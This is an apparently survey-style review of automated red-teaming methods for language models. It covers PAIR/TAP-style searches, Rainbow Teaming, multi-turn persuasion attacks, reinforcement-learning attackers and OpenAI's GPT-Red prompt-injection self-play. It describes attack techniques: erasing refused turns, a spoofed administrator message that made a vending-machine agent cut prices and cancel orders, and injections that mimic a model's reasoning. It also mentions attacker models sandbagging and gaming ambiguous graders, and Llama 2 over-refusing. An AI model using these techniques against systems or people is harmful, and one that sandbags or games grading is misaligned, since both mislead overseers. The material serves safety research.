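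In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran TAP with only 25 queries per request. The search began with seven prompts. In each of three further rounds, it kept the two best prompts and had the attacker write three revisions of each. TAP had the highest overall success rate of the four attacks they compared at about this budget, including PAIR.

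AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues (2023), is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a human-written jailbreak prompt and has a language model produce many variants. It scores the variants with the same token-forcing loss as GCG, keeps the best, exchanges sentences between them and rewrites some of the results. Scoring requires the target's probabilities, so AutoDAN is usually a white-box method, and the main resource it needs is computation. Liu and colleagues report that the prompts stay readable enough to pass perplexity filters.

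GPTFuzzer, by Yu and colleagues (2023), borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs to make it fail. It starts with a pool of jailbreak templates written by people, each with a gap for the harmful request. In each round, it picks a template, has a language model shorten it, extend it or combine it with another, then fills in a request and sends the result to the target model. If a classifier labels the reply a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. The selection rule favours templates that have worked before but also tries ones that have rarely been picked. Yu and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama-2.

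Both methods depend on what people have already discovered, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest can end up with many versions of one idea. This does not matter to someone who needs a single jailbreak, but more versions of the same idea are of little use to a developer who wants to know where a model is weak or needs varied examples to train it on.

### Keeping the best prompt of every kind

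*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that fills a grid with the best solution of each kind, to find prompts that are both varied and effective. If d(x) is the kind of prompt x and f(x) is how well it works, then for each grid cell z the method searches for the prompt with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z.

Their grid, or archive, has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. One iteration has five steps:

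1. Pick a random prompt from the archive as the parent.
2. Pick a cell for the new prompt, with a preference for cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, once to fit the new category and once to fit the new style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the parent.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell, and keep the prompt that drew the more harmful one.

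In the standard algorithm, as *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes it, the search classifies each new solution after creating it. Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier and stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. The judge compares two replies instead of grading one because a fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one cannot score higher.

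A small harmless archive shows why variety and success are separate aims. Suppose a developer has told a model never to name certain flowers or birds, and tests three styles of prompt:

| | Role-play | Misspelling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | works | fails | works |
| Birds | works | fails | works |

Four of the archive's six prompts work, so its ASR is 67%. A search that optimizes only for success might find the role-play prompt about flowers and produce five variations of it, for an ASR of 100%. If the developer then trains the model to resist role-play, all six of those prompts may stop working, and the problem will seem to be solved. The archive would still contain two working translation prompts. Keeping an archive also makes the search easier, because once a translation prompt works for flowers, a small change may make it work for birds.

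Samvelyan and colleagues measured this trade-off on a real archive by removing the filter that rejects prompts too similar to their parents. The ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive was worse because its prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences they share and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and on Vicuna 7B. These figures are hard to compare with PAIR's because the search could choose any request within a category, including the easiest. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming on the 100 fixed requests of JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each. It succeeded on 7 requests according to the benchmark's own classifier and on 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR,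 with the same rewriting model and twice as many prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively. Rainbow Teaming therefore did better by both measures, but how much better depends on which classifier is right.

The archive can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, and the ASR of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, it found new prompts that reached an ASR of 39%.

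*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally requires its evolutionary search to cover six categories of failure, including data leaks and deliberate underperformance, and to keep its prompts varied. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same number of queries found 12. These counts depend on whether similar prompts are treated as one vulnerability or two. Nasr and colleagues, with a far larger group of people, found that humans outperformed automated search.

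### Persuading the target over several turns

All these searches send single messages. In a conversation, the target's earlier replies are also part of its input, so an attacker can start with harmless questions and build on the answers. Crescendo, a method by Russinovich and colleagues, automates this. If the target refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the target's history and tries a different message.

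In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had attacker models conduct the whole conversation. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all reasoning models, which write out a plan before they answer. Each received one set of instructions, with a harmful request and a list of persuasion techniques, and then talked to the target for ten turns. The target could not see the attacker's plan. The experiment covered nine targets and 70 requests. Three language models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as success, meaning the reply gave instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

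The overall success rate was 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. The rates for single targets, which still combine the results of all four attackers, varied widely:

| Target | Requests that reached the top harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
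| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The attackers differed almost as much. Across all targets, DeepSeek-R1 achieved the top score on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or dropped its role and argued against the harmful request. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after obtaining a harmful answer. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail.

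As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of top scores, at 4%. Persuasion seems to have made a large difference, but the control gave each target only one chance to fail per request, compared with 40 in the main experiment. A fairer control would have repeated or reworded the direct request just as often. All four attackers were reasoning models, so the experiment cannot show how much reasoning contributed. Qwen3's failures show that reasoning is not enough. The attackers also mostly used techniques listed in their instructions.

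The judges are another weak point. They agreed well on how to rank replies but only moderately on exact scores, and the success rate depends on one exact score. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, while Grok 3 generated the harmful requests and was also a target and a judge. Hagendorff and colleagues checked only some of the harmful answers for accuracy.

### Choosing which conversation to continue

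When a search has several unfinished conversations, it has to estimate which ones are likely to lead to bad behaviour. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) trained a simple predictor to make this estimate from the target model's internal states.

One study built on Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and a judge scores the transcript. The auditor can go back and try a different message. The experiments covered 18 behaviours, including blackmail and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Most of these are failures of conduct, so the results don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

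The value V of a conversation s combines the judge's score for its latest reply, r(s), with the value of its best continuation s′:

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · max V(s′)

If three turns of a conversation receive scores of 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first two turns get credit for leading to the bad behaviour in the third. A second version uses the average continuation instead of the best.

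To train the predictor, Jao and Lampinen collected scored conversations and calculated these values. They recorded the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, at one layer and averaged them over each turn. They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predict the value from this average. Running the resulting probe adds almost no computation because the target computes its activations anyway.

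The probe guides a beam search over four conversations. At each turn, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes two messages for each conversation. The target answers all eight, and the search continues the four resulting conversations with the highest predicted values. The target gives 96 replies over 12 turns. The outcome is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that any reply receives for each behaviour, averaged over the 18 behaviours.

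| How the search chose what to continue | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri with the same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe for the average continuation | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe for the best continuation | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

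Most of the improvement came from keeping several conversations going, since even choosing among them at random beat Petri by 0.15 or more. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per search to make its predictions.

A well-behaved new model produces few bad conversations for training probes. Jao and Lampinen therefore ran old conversations with the 4B model through larger models, recorded their activations and kept each conversation's original score. Probes trained this way worked as well on the 12B and 27B models as probes trained on those models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, these probes reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

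The token budget doesn't count the conversations collected to train the probe, only the search. Because the result is the highest of many scores, one overly harsh verdict from the judge can raise it. The method also needs activations, so only developers and people with open-weight models can use it. So far, Jao and Lampinen have tested it only on the Gemma family.

### Unequal budgets and old targets

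These results do not give a ranking of the methods, because each study allowed a different number of attempts and counted something different.

| Study | Budget | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Up to 90 queries per request | Requests with at least one jailbreak |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 2,000 iterations for 100 prompts | Prompts in the final archive that work |
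| Hagendorff and colleagues | 40 replies per request and target | Requests with at least one top score |
| Jao and Lampinen | 96 replies per search | Highest score of any reply |

Even the simplest strategy, Best-of-N sampling, which tries random variations of a prompt, succeeds more often when it tries more of them. As of late 2026, all the models that PAIR and Rainbow Teaming attacked are at least two generations behind, and developers have replaced most of the models that Hagendorff and colleagues attacked. The search methods may still work on current models, but the old success rates do not show how well.

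### The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running the same attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs of models. They wanted to know how red-teaming changes when the target is more capable than the attacker.

The attackers were 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Safety-trained models typically refuse to help with red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues first "unlocked" the attackers by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets kept their safety training and also had a system prompt with instructions to be safe. They included closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

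The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which tries a list of persuasion techniques without revising its prompts. Each attack made 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. An attack succeeded on a request if a separate judge found at least one harmful reply, and the score for each pair of models came from its most successful attack. The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

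The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their capability, as measured by exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). Success fell as the target's score rose, slowly up to 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a curve for each target. They measured the gap on a logarithmic scale, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

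logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

The gap is zero when both models have the same score and negative when the target's is higher. The slope k determines how quickly ASR falls as the gap becomes more negative, and b determines the ASR when the gap is zero. The logit keeps the predicted ASR between 0 and 100% and gives the curve an S shape. A curve fitted to targets from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family also predicted results on the closed reasoning models quite well, although it was fitted without any of their data.

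The general level of the curve is less certain. For a forecast, Panfilov and colleagues used k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which they describe as the median over nearly all targets. These values imply a 31% success rate when the attacker and target have equal scores. But the individual curves they list for the same kinds of targets have median k and b of about 1.45 and 1.2, which imply 77%. Success falls as the target gets stronger under both sets of values, but predictions for a specific attacker and target can differ widely. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%, the gap is −1.25, and the predicted success rate is 5% with the first set and 36% with the second.

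The study's design may also partly explain the drop for the strongest targets. To save money, Panfilov and colleagues did not run Crescendo or PAP against closed models, and ran TAP against them only with the most capable attackers. The best result for a closed target therefore comes from a smaller set of attacks. Crescendo and PAP did relatively well against robust targets, so leaving them out could have lowered the best results for closed models.

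Factors other than capability also protect a model. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. Llama 2 is known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Newer models may be harder to attack partly because of better safety training, and exam scores cannot separate this effect from that of capability.

When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge inside the PAIR loop, it barely affected the share of requests achieved within 25 attempts. A better judge only made the top-ranked prompt more likely to be one that worked. Developers can therefore save compute by using a weaker judge during the search and a better one at the end. Every attacker had a higher success rate on ClearHarm, another set of requests, than on HarmBench, but stronger attackers still did better.

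An attacker model's success correlated more strongly with its multiple-choice exam scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in the natural sciences and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers are skilled at persuasion. However, capable models do well in nearly every subject, and a multiple-choice exam does not test persuasion.

They also used the curve to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. This is speculative, since they represented a human by an assumed exam score of 89.8%. An exam score doesn't reflect how people learn from one attempt to the next or share what they find.

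### When the defender's best model is the attacker

A developer can use each new model to attack itself, which keeps the capability gap at zero. The decline that Panfilov and colleagues forecast for a fixed attacker would then not apply, and the success rate would depend on b, which mostly reflects how well safety training works. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted success rate is 94% against Qwen2.5-72B and only 2% against Llama-2-7B.

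This makes attacks by a developer's own model a more demanding test than attacks by the weaker models most outsiders can use. If the developer's model fails with a large budget, less capable attackers using the same methods will probably fail too. However, the study used no closed models as attackers, and every closed model it targeted scored higher than all the attackers it faced. Any prediction about attacks between equally strong frontier models is therefore an extrapolation.

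The attacker model also has to cooperate. GPT-3.5 was a poor attacker for Chao and colleagues, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped attacking after it had succeeded. A developer can use a version of its own model without refusal training as the attacker, but outsiders can do this only with open-weight models. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that an attacker might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, which would make the target look safer than it is.

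Even a willing and capable attacker model may miss effective strategies. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods did not find some strategies that people discovered, such as spreading a request over several turns, and that these strategies then worked on many models. This is a reason to keep human red-teamers and to give their discoveries to the attacker model.

A released model also stays the same while attackers improve. An open model released a year later may be more capable than the target, so the capability gap that protected the target at release can reverse. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out. An exam score could also understate the threat from a small model trained specifically for jailbreaking, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such models have so far often transferred poorly to newer targets.

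## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

Most of the methods described so far leave the attacker model unchanged. PAIR's attacker, for example, uses its earlier attempts at a request to write the next one, but none of them carry over to the next request. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's parameters after every batch of attempts, so what the attacker learns from one request can help with others. Training takes far more computation than a single search, and the attacker often ends up repeating one trick.

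### One model writes questions for another

The basic setup comes from a DeepMind paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive. The question writer and the chatbot both used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot was just the pretrained model with a hand-written introduction in its prompt, so the experiment did not test safety training.

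Perez and colleagues produced questions in four ways, most of which built on the results of the one before:

1. They asked the writer for a list of questions and sampled half a million. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.
2. They put five of the sampled questions into the prompt as examples, strongly favouring those that had worked. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1.
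3. They fine-tuned the writer on the questions that had worked.
4. They trained the fine-tuned writer further by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − r) as the reward.

In the fourth method, the question-writing model was penalized for drifting away from its starting version. The penalty used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the weakest penalty tried, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to repeatedly ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because the chatbot answered that question badly. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as a set written by paid human adversaries.

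All these counts rely on the classifier. If a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise using it only to pick out candidates for a further check.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It follows from the goal of the training. If π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and R(x) is the average reward for that prompt, an attacker trained only for success maximizes

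J = Σ π(x) · R(x)

Suppose in the "marigold" example that a prompt about garden flowers works 90% of the time and a translation prompt works 80%. An attacker that alternates between them succeeds 85% of the time, while one that always uses the flower prompt succeeds 90%. Maximizing J therefore eliminates the translation prompt, although the developer needs to know about both.

A KL penalty softens the effect. If the penalty has weight β and the starting model is π₀, the best attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β). If the two prompts are equally likely under the starting model, the best attacker uses the flower prompt 2.7 times as often as the translation prompt when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. A heavy penalty preserves variety but keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at attacking.

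Collapse can happen even when two prompts work equally well, because the attacker learns only from the prompts it happens to write. Several recent attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the successful wordings more probable, so the next group contains more prompts like them. The formula gives no extra credit for a new kind of success.

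*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) attributes the narrowing to this combination of a success-only reward and comparison within groups. Prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled earlier failures, so successive updates kept pushing the attacker in the same direction. The size of the updates made little difference.

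An attacker that has collapsed into writing nearly identical prompts can succeed often against one model and rarely against another. *TriPlay-RL* trained one attacker without a changing defender or a penalty for repetition. That attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against a small Nvidia Nemotron model but 0.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its diversity score was 0.004, where 0 means that the prompts are practically identical.

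### Adding novelty to the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for writing something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker to maximize the average value of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

Here R(y) is the toxicity of the target's reply y, and the second term is the usual KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the attacker itself considered the prompt unlikely, and so encourages random behaviour. The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ is minus the self-BLEU score of the prompt against every earlier prompt in the training run, so it falls when the attacker reuses sequences of words. B₂ does the same for meaning:

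B₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

The sum covers all earlier prompts x′. The sentence embedding φ turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The function cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction.

An attacker that chooses at random among ten known prompts has some entropy but produces no new prompts. A novelty reward falls with every repetition, which pushes the attacker to try different prompts. In the experiments, the novelty terms reduced the overlap in wording, but the entropy bonus alone did not. Sampling from the attacker at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, helped less than the novelty terms.

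Hong and colleagues used the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the attacker. When the target was also a GPT-2 model, training with the new reward elicited about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the prompts were more varied and also elicited more toxic replies, probably because successful prompts were harder to find, which made exploration more useful.

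Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with RLHF, the attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier flagged as toxic, although Meta had reported a rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. This result is much weaker than it first appears, because the main examples in the paper are polite replies that make no sense. In one, the model declines to describe playing college football because it is supposedly not a real activity, and the classifier gives this a 51% probability of being toxic. In another, the model says that a language model cannot become a doctor, which scores 94%. The search seems to have found classifier mistakes at least as often as failures of safety training.

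Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the same model for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew a flagged reply, which the paper presents as a sign of automation's strength. However, the automated search made far more attempts. If it generated about 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction-following experiments, only 0.5% of them drew a flagged reply. At that rate, 100 prompts would have at least an even chance of drawing none.

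Later attempts to reward variety have had mixed results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term sometimes produced a more successful and more varied attacker, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed into very poor attackers. Another approach borrows from GFlowNets, which train a model to sample solutions in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that this adds variety mostly within a few easy types of attack. It proposes changing the target during training and periodically resetting the attacker, so that the attacker starts again on whatever weaknesses remain.

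### Varied goals, and attempts that must differ

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the problem into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first generates a large and varied list of goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. Varied goals are easy to generate because the first step doesn't have to produce attacks that work.

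Each goal has an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. For example, if the harmless goal is to make a chatbot recommend daily exercise, the criterion is whether the reply does so. The judge, a language model, answers yes or no, and the probability of "yes" becomes the reward. Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward. This reward makes reinforcement learning possible for prompt injection, where a general classifier would not work because whether a reply is wrong depends on what the user asked for.

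Varied goals still left the attacker free to use one style for all of them. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal in a row, with its earlier attempts in view, and rewarded each new attempt p_T for differing from the most similar earlier one:

R_div = 1 − max sim(style(p_t), style(p_T)), over all t < T

The function sim measures similarity based on the cosine. The style of a prompt is its embedding after the part that reflects the goal has been subtracted. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for style, and that two prompts have the embeddings (3, 1) and (−2, 1). Their cosine is −0.71, so they look very different. Without the topic, both become (0, 1), and their cosine is 1. The attacker has used the same style for two topics, so it earns no diversity reward. In real embeddings, topic and style do not occupy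 separate numbers, so the algorithm finds the directions that the current batch of goals spans and removes them.

The total reward multiplies the scores for success, diversity and staying short. A near-zero score on any of the main terms therefore brings the total close to zero, which stops the attacker from neglecting one aim to do better on another. The length penalty is necessary because the attacker could otherwise make its prompts "different" by adding irrelevant text. The first attempt has no earlier attempts to differ from, so a score for staying close to an example of the goal replaces the diversity score.

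The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The table gives the jailbreak results, with success determined by OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The last column shows how often the reply also met the criterion for the assigned goal.

| Attacker training | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity | Assigned goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
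| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Same, with diversity measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

An untrained attacker that saw one example scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1% of the time. Training for success alone removed nearly all of this diversity, and the new method recovered more than half of it with a moderate drop in success. The last column shows that the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals and wrote whatever set off the moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the novelty method's prompts looked rather uniform to a human reader despite their better diversity score. Results also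 varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 42 percentage points in the novelty method's success rate over three runs.

The conflict did not arise in the prompt-injection experiment because the rule-based reward was the only measure of success. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, while the trained attackers succeeded between 32% and 42% of the time with almost no loss of overall diversity.

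### Self-play and GPT-Red

Most of the attackers above trained against a fixed target. In self-play, the target trains at the same time as the attacker. Once the target learns to resist a trick, that trick stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another.

The largest published example is GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026), which OpenAI built to attack its own models and does not release. Training started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Most of the training was on prompt injection against agents, models that use tools such as web search, email or a command line to carry out a user's task.

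The threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and do, restricts GPT-Red to what an outsider might plausibly control. In a typical task, it can alter one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It sees the user's latest message and the original text it will change. It cannot read the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times, and the answers often include token probabilities.

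GPT-Red makes these queries through a tool. It writes a draft attack to a file and submits it. The tool inserts the draft into the defender's task, runs the defender, and returns a record of its actions, often with comments from a judge. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates many variants. In one task, it learned to find a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the possibilities. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if each answer ruled out half of the remaining values, 14 queries would be enough to identify it.

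One round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program draws a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses the place where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a simulated password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender until it is satisfied, then submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
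4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the valid attack at the chosen place and lets the defender continue its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

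Without the checks in step 4, the attacker would learn to cheat. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a gardening page, GPT-Red controls one paragraph of the page, and the goal is a summary that contains "marigold". If GPT-Red could change the user's request, it would succeed every time without testing the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Ordinary code and language-model judges therefore check that the attack stays in its assigned place, has the right format and keeps to any length limit. For jailbreaks, they also reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change.

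Some cheating is harder to rule out. In tasks where the defender had to obey a developer's rule, attackers often targeted cases where the rule was ambiguous. One rule forbade emojis and symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though a person probably would not have.

Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick worked on all of them and the attacker did better by probing each one for its own weakness. In a test with nine defenders whose parameters were frozen, attacks developed against one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponent. The claim that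 GPT-Red's attacks are varied within a single task is based on reading examples, without a published diversity score.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the model, compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The result reverses what Nasr and colleagues found a year earlier, when people beat automated search.

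The two comparisons measure different things, though. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any one person succeeded. Wallace and colleagues describe their figure as an average success rate, and if it averages over individual human attacks, it is weak evidence of what the best of many people could do. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI models and could test its drafts on the defender before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it does not consider.

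Comparisons with GPT-5.5 help separate the effect of training from the effect of the query tool. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human participants. It did considerably better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. In another test, both models attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped improving while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, training for this task must account for the difference. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' warning that general exam scores can understate how dangerous a specially trained attacker is.

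In a separate experiment, an attacker that used the tool to refine its drafts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacker was an ordinary prompted model without refusal training, so the result is evidence that the tool helps but does not measure the effect of GPT-Red's training.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an Andon Labs AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the live agent a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system.

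Some of GPT-Red's discoveries were new to OpenAI. The best known is a type of injection that imitates the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Another research group found the same weakness independently. These attacks appeared only late in training, after the defenders had learned to resist simpler ones. OpenAI has since used them to make GPT-5.6 more resistant.

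The results provide much less evidence about content-policy jailbreaks, because all the headline comparisons concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on these jailbreaks, on attacks over several turns and on images. Skill at one kind of attack may not carry over to another. OpenAI keeps the model internal, so outside researchers cannot run it on other companies' systems.

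### Smaller self-play studies

Academic groups have tried the same idea on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *MART* (2023), an early version, fine-tuned an attacker and a defender in turn, each on the other's latest output, without reinforcement learning. The rate of unsafe replies fell by 84.7% according to a reward model but by only 53.7% according to human evaluators, so a good part of the apparent gain may have come from the choice of judge.

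*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it answers. In each role it first writes out reasoning that the other role cannot see. The defender loses points for harmful replies and for refusing harmless requests, so it cannot score well by refusing everything.

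Liu and colleagues justify the method with an argument from game theory. The attacker and the defender play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, which the argument assumes scores 0, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker can always choose the prompt on which the defender does worst, so at equilibrium the defender scores no lower than that average on any prompt. Every reply is therefore safe by the reward model's scoring. Liu and colleagues accept that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The argument also requires an attacker that would find any prompt that elicits an unsafe reply, which no existing method can guarantee.

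Their evidence on variety is stronger. They sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. However, self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so a changing defender was not enough to make attacks varied.

Other studies suggest that a changing defender slows the collapse without stopping it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much of its original variety an attacker retained. Halfway through 24 training iterations, it retained 50% against a fixed defender and 89% against one that was also training. Three other runs with a changing defender ended at 61% to 63% after 24 updates of the attacker, while the success rate was still rising. In *TriPlay-RL*, where a judge trained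 alongside the attacker and defender, the changing defender did more for variety than an explicit penalty for repetition. Adding the penalty to the collapsed attacker raised its diversity score from 0.004 to 0.156. Training all three models together without the penalty raised it to 0.514, and using both raised it to 0.588. Success against the resistant Llama model also rose, but only from 0.2% to 6.6%.

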